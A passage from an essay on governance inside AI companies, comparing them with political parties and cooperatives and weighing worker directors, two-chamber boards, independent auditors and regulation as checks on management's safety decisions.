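| Cost of exit | Small for ordinary members, large for anyone with a political career | Salary and unvested shares, sometimes a visa |

A party leader who beats the critics this year has to win again later, and any ambitious colleague can take up the critics' cause. Michels noticed that leaders listen to the rank and file mainly when a rival is about to win them over, so discontented members are valuable to a leader's rivals. In a company, an executive who wants the top job needs the directors' support, and being known as the spokesman for unhappy staff would probably hurt his chances. Dissent in a company can therefore be widespread for years without finding a powerful sponsor.

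An employee also risks more than a party member by opposing the leadership. A Labour member who denounces the leader at the party conference may never become a candidate, but she keeps her job and her house. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked nearly $2 million merely by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which is very expensive opposition by Strauss's test.

Control of the agenda is the party tactic that companies can copy most easily, because they have no conference to manage. Executives decide whether to hold a staff meeting and what will be discussed there. They can also give critics new jobs, as when OpenAI made the head of its Mission Alignment team "chief futurist". Gaitskell had to offer Bevan something that a man with his own following would accept, whereas a safety researcher's following is usually a few colleagues who report to the same managers.

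A company can dismiss members of a faction where a party would have to expel them, and dismissal needs less preparation. To expel members of Militant, Labour held inquiries, drew up a register of approved groups and fought Militant in court. But a company that openly banned a faction could get into more legal trouble than a party would, because American and British law protect union activity.

Nomination thresholds have no close equivalent in a company, because staff don't choose among candidates. An anonymous survey of all employees is a close equivalent of a direct ballot, and management can use it to tell the organisers of a petition that most of their colleagues disagree. This may be true, and management is entitled to find out. But employees can answer only the questions management asks, just as Labour's members in 1996 could answer only what the party's leaders asked them.

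Managers of AI companies are more vulnerable to departures than party leaders are. A party that loses a few hundred members loses their dues and some help at elections, but an AI company may depend on a few hundred people who could work for a rival next month. This gives those employees bargaining power that doesn't depend on formal rules. They can also use their skills to start a new company. When four former ministers left Labour in 1981 to found the Social Democratic Party, it and its Liberal allies won 25% of the vote at the next election but only 23 of the 650 seats. The people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 didn't have to overcome an electoral system, though they did need a lot of outside investment.

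### Founders, cooperatives and popular bosses

At some companies the chief executive doesn't really answer to the directors. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares but controls roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Anthropic's founders have similar voting power, although the trust limits their control of the board. Michels thought aristocratic leaders were safer from surprises than democratic ones, and founders with special shares are safer still. Since investors can't remove them, they are also free to make an expensive concession to their staff, or to refuse one.

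Worker cooperatives are companies governed somewhat like mass-membership parties. In each cooperative of the Mondragon group, in the Basque Country, the worker-members have one vote each to elect a governing council, which appoints the manager. In 1974 some members at Ulgor, the oldest and largest of the cooperatives, went on strike over a new job-grading system. The elected council expelled 17 of them, and a general assembly of the members upheld the decision, though the cooperative readmitted them some years later. The strikers could put their case to voters, which no employee of OpenAI can do, but this didn't protect them from losing their jobs. Mondragon also employs many people, especially abroad, who are not members and can't vote.

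A cooperative on this model would have trouble building a leading AI system. Its members normally supply much of the capital and don't like to sell votes to outsiders, but no group of researchers could pay for the computing power from their savings.

Staff can also influence who leads a company without having a vote. OpenAI's employees did this in November 2023, when they threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. A similar revolt took place in 2014 at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain whose employees did not have scarce expertise. The board, controlled by one branch of the owning family, dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees, who had no union, refused to deliver goods, and customers shopped elsewhere. After about two months, Demoulas returned to run the company under a deal to buy out his relatives for more than $1.5 billion.

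Such a revolt confirms a leader whom people think they can't do without, as the re-election of the Italian deputies did in 1906. It isn't much like an ordinary election, because employees declare their support in public and no rival candidate stands. They can't attach conditions to their support, and they have no right to a second vote. In September 2025 the Market Basket board dismissed Demoulas again, and this time the stores stayed open.

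### Where Michels's law fits a company badly

Michels described how democratic organizations become oligarchies, but an AI company was never a democracy, and its staff did not elect its first chief executive. Calling the company an oligarchy is accurate but uninformative, as it would be for an army. Executives can fairly say that they have broken no promise to their employees by making the decisions themselves.

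The law fits shareholders better than staff, because shareholders elect the directors, at least formally. In a large company, most of them own too little to bother voting. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that managers effectively controlled nearly half of the 200 largest American companies, because ownership was so scattered that no shareholder could challenge them. The managers had the information and ran the voting, much as the SPD's officials did.

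Michels's point about purpose is also relevant because some AI companies made such a promise. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Anthropic has long argued that it needs to build the most advanced models to make AI safer. People who believe this have good reason to protect the company, since they think its survival serves everyone. The SPD's officials reasoned similarly about their party. The argument may be right, but it can justify almost any decision that keeps the company ahead, so someone ought to be able to say in advance what would count against it.

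Finally, the law applies to the bodies that employees create. If the staff of Google DeepMind win union recognition, a few organisers will learn employment law, keep the mailing list and get to know the managers they negotiate with. Most of their colleagues will be glad to let them do this work. AI researchers share some of the printers' advantages, since they are highly educated and often spend their free time with one another. But their pay is far less equal, and an organiser who loses an internal election goes back to work for the employer she has been opposing.

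## Arrangements that are harder to hollow out

In Germany, an organiser who returned to her old job would have some protection. An employer can't ordinarily dismiss a works councillor during her term or in the year after it. It can still dismiss her for serious misconduct, but while she is in office the employer needs the consent of the works council or, if the council refuses, of a labour court.

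Elections, independent budgets, rights to information and publication, and powers to delay or veto a decision counter other kinds of containment. Determined managers can get around any of these safeguards, most easily when the safeguard is only a company policy. Google, for example, dropped its promise about weapons without asking the staff whose petition had led to it. Contracts, company charters and laws are harder to change.

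### Protection, money and information

Protection from dismissal stops management from removing a critic, or frightening others by removing one. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been German works councillors, the company would first have had to convince their fellow councillors or a judge. Appointed staff can have similar protection. European law requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who reports to top management and may not be dismissed or penalised for doing the job. But management can still leave a protected critic out of meetings, move her work to a new department, or pay her to leave.

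An independent budget prevents management from withholding resources from a body it has promised to support. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask senior managers for chips. The company could instead have reserved particular machines for the team and let only the team's head release them to anyone else. Vague wording weakens this safeguard. *Towards a Right to Shape AI* (2026), by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which advised the Spanish government, proposes that companies pay for two experts a year to help their European works councils "for a reasonable number of hours". A hostile employer could spend a long time arguing about what is reasonable.

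A right to information is meant to stop management from telling representatives only what suits it. Management can still deliver the documents late, bury the important page among a thousand others, or settle the matter in conversation before any document exists. The right is also of little use to representatives who can't interpret what they receive, so one of their experts would specialise in AI. German works councils have been able to consult an outside expert on AI since 2021.

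French law partly addresses the problem of consulting workers too late. A works council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it brings in an expert, and that period starts only when the employer has supplied the information. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council, although the company described the rollout as a pilot. The ruling delayed the rollout and gave the council a chance to be heard, but the council's opinion would not bind the company.

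### Publication, delay and veto

A panel's right to publish its advice stops management from hiding that advice. Full publication might reveal a trade secret or a dangerous ability of the model, but the panel could still publish one sentence saying that it had advised against a release and the company had gone ahead. The right is much weaker if the company decides when it applies.

Under its current safety policy, Anthropic helps decide whether the risk reports it publishes on its models get outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent third party reviews a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". The policy is stricter when the decision to go ahead with a model rests partly on how little it would add to existing risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some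 of the directors, must then both approve the report.

If representatives can delay or veto a decision, management can't listen politely and then do what it had planned. Management can try to get around this power by changing what counts as a decision. A veto over releases may not cover a model that the company uses only internally or shows to a few customers as a "preview". Internal use may be more dangerous than a preview if the model is being used to help build its successor. Management can also announce a launch date before asking for consent, so that anyone who refuses looks like a saboteur.

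The power to delay may suit a body of appointed experts better than a veto. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop them. A safety panel with a similar power could make management defend a release in public without taking over the running of the company.

### Worker directors in Germany and Finland

Elections prevent management from appointing agreeable representatives. Employers can still influence the candidates, as Siemens did, or reward the winners, as Volkswagen did. The winners may also have too few votes to change a decision. If employees elect three of a board's nine directors, those three need support from two of the other six to win a vote.

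*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) provides good evidence on what happens when workers hold a third of the board seats. It uses a sudden change in German law. Stock corporations had to give worker representatives that share of seats, but a reform abolished the rule for corporations founded after August 1994 and kept it for slightly older ones. Companies founded just before and just after the cut-off should otherwise be much alike, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the worker directors. The economists also made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check that 1994 was not just an unusual year to start a company.

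The study found no effect on wages or on how pay varied within companies, even where wages were particularly flexible. It also found no change in workers' share of the companies' income. Jäger and colleagues noted in a brief on the study that the effects were no larger in industries where works councils were more common.

The study found no sign that investors put less money into companies with worker directors, as critics had predicted they would because workers could claim more of the profits. According to a summary that accompanied Jäger and colleagues' working paper, companies with worker directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital. The abstract is more cautious and says that shared governance "if anything" increases investment.

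In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a weaker right to representation, either on the board or on an advisory council, mainly to improve communication with management. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared changes at these companies after the law took effect with changes over the same years at companies it did not cover. If productivity had risen by 6% at the covered companies and 4% at the others (invented numbers), this method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute the extra two percentage points to the law.

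The law raised productivity, which suggests that managers and workers learned something from each other. It had no effect on how many people chose to leave. Under Hirschman's theory, resignations should fall when workers have a voice, because they have less need to leave. In the 2024 version of the study, Harju and colleagues report at most small improvements in other measures of job quality, but they also found that companies with representatives made fewer involuntary job cuts during a recession. In an earlier version, they found similarly limited effects from a second Finnish reform, which introduced shop-floor representation in 2008.

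Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed this research in *What Does Codetermination Do?*. They concluded that codetermination, the general name for such rights, has zero or small positive effects on workers and companies, though the evidence does not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job security. They also looked at countries that reformed their codetermination laws between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the economy or the quality of industrial relations.

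These results may reassure investors that worker directors do little harm, but disappoint people who want a check on management, because a body that changes nothing measurable may have little power. Both readings can be right, since a minority of the board can't block anything and so gives investors little to fear. One explanation Jäger and colleagues offer is that existing laws "convey little authority to workers". They also suggest that countries with such laws already have a lot of informal consultation, and that unions and collective bargaining may already do much of what worker directors would do.

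Investors may mind more when workers have more board seats. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that German companies with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives traded at a 31% discount to those where workers had a third of the seats. But the law requires equal numbers mainly at the largest companies, which differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one based on the 1994 cut-off.

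Even with half the seats, workers in most large German companies can't win a tied vote, because the chair has a second vote and the shareholders' side can choose the chair. A growing company can also convert into a "European company", a legal form available across the EU, before it reaches the size at which workers get half the seats. It can then generally keep its existing arrangement however large it becomes.

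The German and Finnish evidence weakens the claim that worker directors would ruin an AI company. It doesn't show whether they would make the company's models safer, because none of these studies measured whether worker directors stopped a dangerous product. Worker directors might have no effect on pay and still get the board to look at an alarming test result.

### A company with two chambers

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants to give workers enough votes to block company decisions. According to a profile in Prospect, she began by studying supermarket cashiers in the early 2000s. They told her they worked for much more than the pay, and she concluded that people form many of their political ideas at work. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she argues that a company governs its workers and therefore needs their consent.

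She calls workers "labour investors". Shareholders invest capital, while workers invest "their lives, their health and their futures", as Social Europe's *Democratise Firms to Save Democracy and the Planet* puts it. Under her system of "economic bicameralism", each group elects its own chamber, and a decision needs a majority in both. The difference from an ordinary board with equal numbers from each group is easiest to see with ten representatives on each side.

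| Plan | Investors' representatives in favour | Workers' representatives in favour | One board of 20 | Two chambers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors want it, workers don't | 10 | 1 | Passes, 11 to 9 | Fails |
| Workers want it, investors don't | 1 | 10 | Passes, 11 to 9 | Fails |
| Both are lukewarm | 6 | 6 | Passes, 12 to 8 | Passes |

On the single board, managers who have the investors' support need to win over only one worker representative. With two chambers they need six, so promoting or secretly paying a few people would achieve much less. More plans fail with two chambers, however, so the rule for handling disagreements matters a good deal. A deadlock blocks a model's release if both chambers must consent to it, but allows the release if both must object to stop it.

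Ferreras chaired the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, whose 13 members advised the Spanish government (University of Oxford, 2026). The committee proposed giving workers a third of the board seats in companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. A company could instead give its works council a vote equal to the board's, which would come close to having two chambers.

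The committee also wants European works councils to share decisions about introducing AI in their own workplaces, again with a majority needed in both the council and the board. At an AI company, staff could apparently veto the use of a model to automate their own research, which may be among the riskiest things the company does, but they could influence the sale of the same model to an army only through the board.

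These are proposals, and the committee thought it unlikely that the EU would include the works council plan in its current reform. European works councils exist only in companies with at least 1,000 employees in the EU, including 150 in each of two member states. They would not represent Google DeepMind's researchers in London or most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 20 November 2026 Ferreras and her allies were due to present the argument in the British Parliament at an invitation-only conference on worker voice in the leading AI laboratories. The programme, Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition*, listed Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, as host. Research centres at Oxford and Harvard convened the conference, which had 100 places for policymakers, laboratory staff, unions and scholars. The speakers were to include John Chadfield,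 whose union is seeking recognition at DeepMind.

The day was to end with a public pledge, introduced by a speech from Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister. No text of the pledge appears to be public. Its value would depend largely on whether laboratories signed it, and not only scholars and unions, because only a laboratory can promise that its staff may delay a release.

### Who hires the checker?

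Outside evaluators don't rely on the company they examine for promotion, but they may rely on it for access or future contracts. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this dependence matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

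For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It is also easier to measure smoke again than to check a judgement that an AI model is safe. But the results are a good reason to ask who chooses and pays any AI auditor.

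The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 have the same weakness as Gujarat's original system if the company picks them and can decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator who refuses payment would still need access to models and staff, which only the company can provide. Working inside the company lets an evaluator see a problem while people are still arguing about it, but this depends on employees' freedom to talk. Whoever replaces Tomek Korbak as OpenAI's main contact with METR may be more guarded than he was, whatever the real reason for his dismissal.

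In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included audits and independent evaluators, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Companies that only promise to be evaluated still choose and pay their evaluators, and a law could give both jobs to someone else.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The committee could be useful if it hired the auditor. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board to appoint, pay and oversee the accountants who check its books, so that executives don't choose the people who examine their figures. The committee would still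 need independent members, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who joins it.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits that a company can't cancel when relations with its auditor become difficult. But annual audits also give the auditor steady income, so an auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. A state agency could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on all developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

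Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on companies for access but not for money. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anything will happen if it and the company disagree about the model's safety. The report lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including no independent verification of safety claims, no power to halt deployment, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

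Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he is offering companies the institute's help with evaluation, which they can presumably decline.

A public body can also lose its independence to the government that funds it. The American counterpart of the British institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US government has also been much less keen on guardrails.

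### Speed, leaks, self-interest and rivals

Sharing power takes time. Opponents of worker representation have argued since at least 1979, when the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling wrote about it, that it slows decisions and deters investors, according to VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance*. The German evidence goes against the claim about investors, at least when workers have a third of the seats, but is less informative about speed. A lead over competitors in AI may last only a few months, and a month of consultation could use up much of it. A company could limit the delay by requiring consent only for its most capable new models and setting a deadline for the answer. It should not require consent to withdraw a model, because that may have to happen within hours.

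Giving more people access to test results also increases the risk of leaks. Under the Spanish committee's proposals, elected directors would have the same duties as other directors, which normally include confidentiality. That protects the company, but employees can't judge a representative who isn't allowed to tell them anything. If the board published how each director voted, without the technical details, employees would have some basis for judging their representatives.

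A harder objection is that staff have interests of their own. The Finnish representatives may have helped save jobs, as their voters would have wanted, but nobody elected them to protect the public. Many employees at AI companies own shares, so a chamber they elected might vote much as the investors do. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors both wanted Sam Altman back, so two chambers, one for each group, would quickly have agreed.

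Spain's International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work offers a partial answer. It wants companies to identify everyone whose labour contributes to their products, including the data workers in poorer countries who help prepare training material, so that they can have representatives too. These workers seldom own shares in the company, but they would have their own concerns, probably starting with pay. The boards of large German coal and steel companies have equal numbers of shareholder and worker representatives, plus a neutral member whom both sides help to choose. An AI company could add several such members to represent the public, though someone would have to decide who was neutral.

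AI companies most often object that their rivals would face no such limits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued in its policy document that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

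The risk of falling behind competitors is a serious argument against giving staff a veto at only one company, but a much weaker one against safeguards that take little time. Anthropic would not fall behind OpenAI because a panel published a sentence of disagreement, or because the company had to show a judge some evidence before dismissing a safety researcher.

Companies could avoid the disadvantage of delay by all delaying together. On 3 September 2026 the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", according to the California State Senate. They called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The framework would still need the companies' agreement.

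A law can bind every company within its reach, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, which limits what Britain or Spain can do alone. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.
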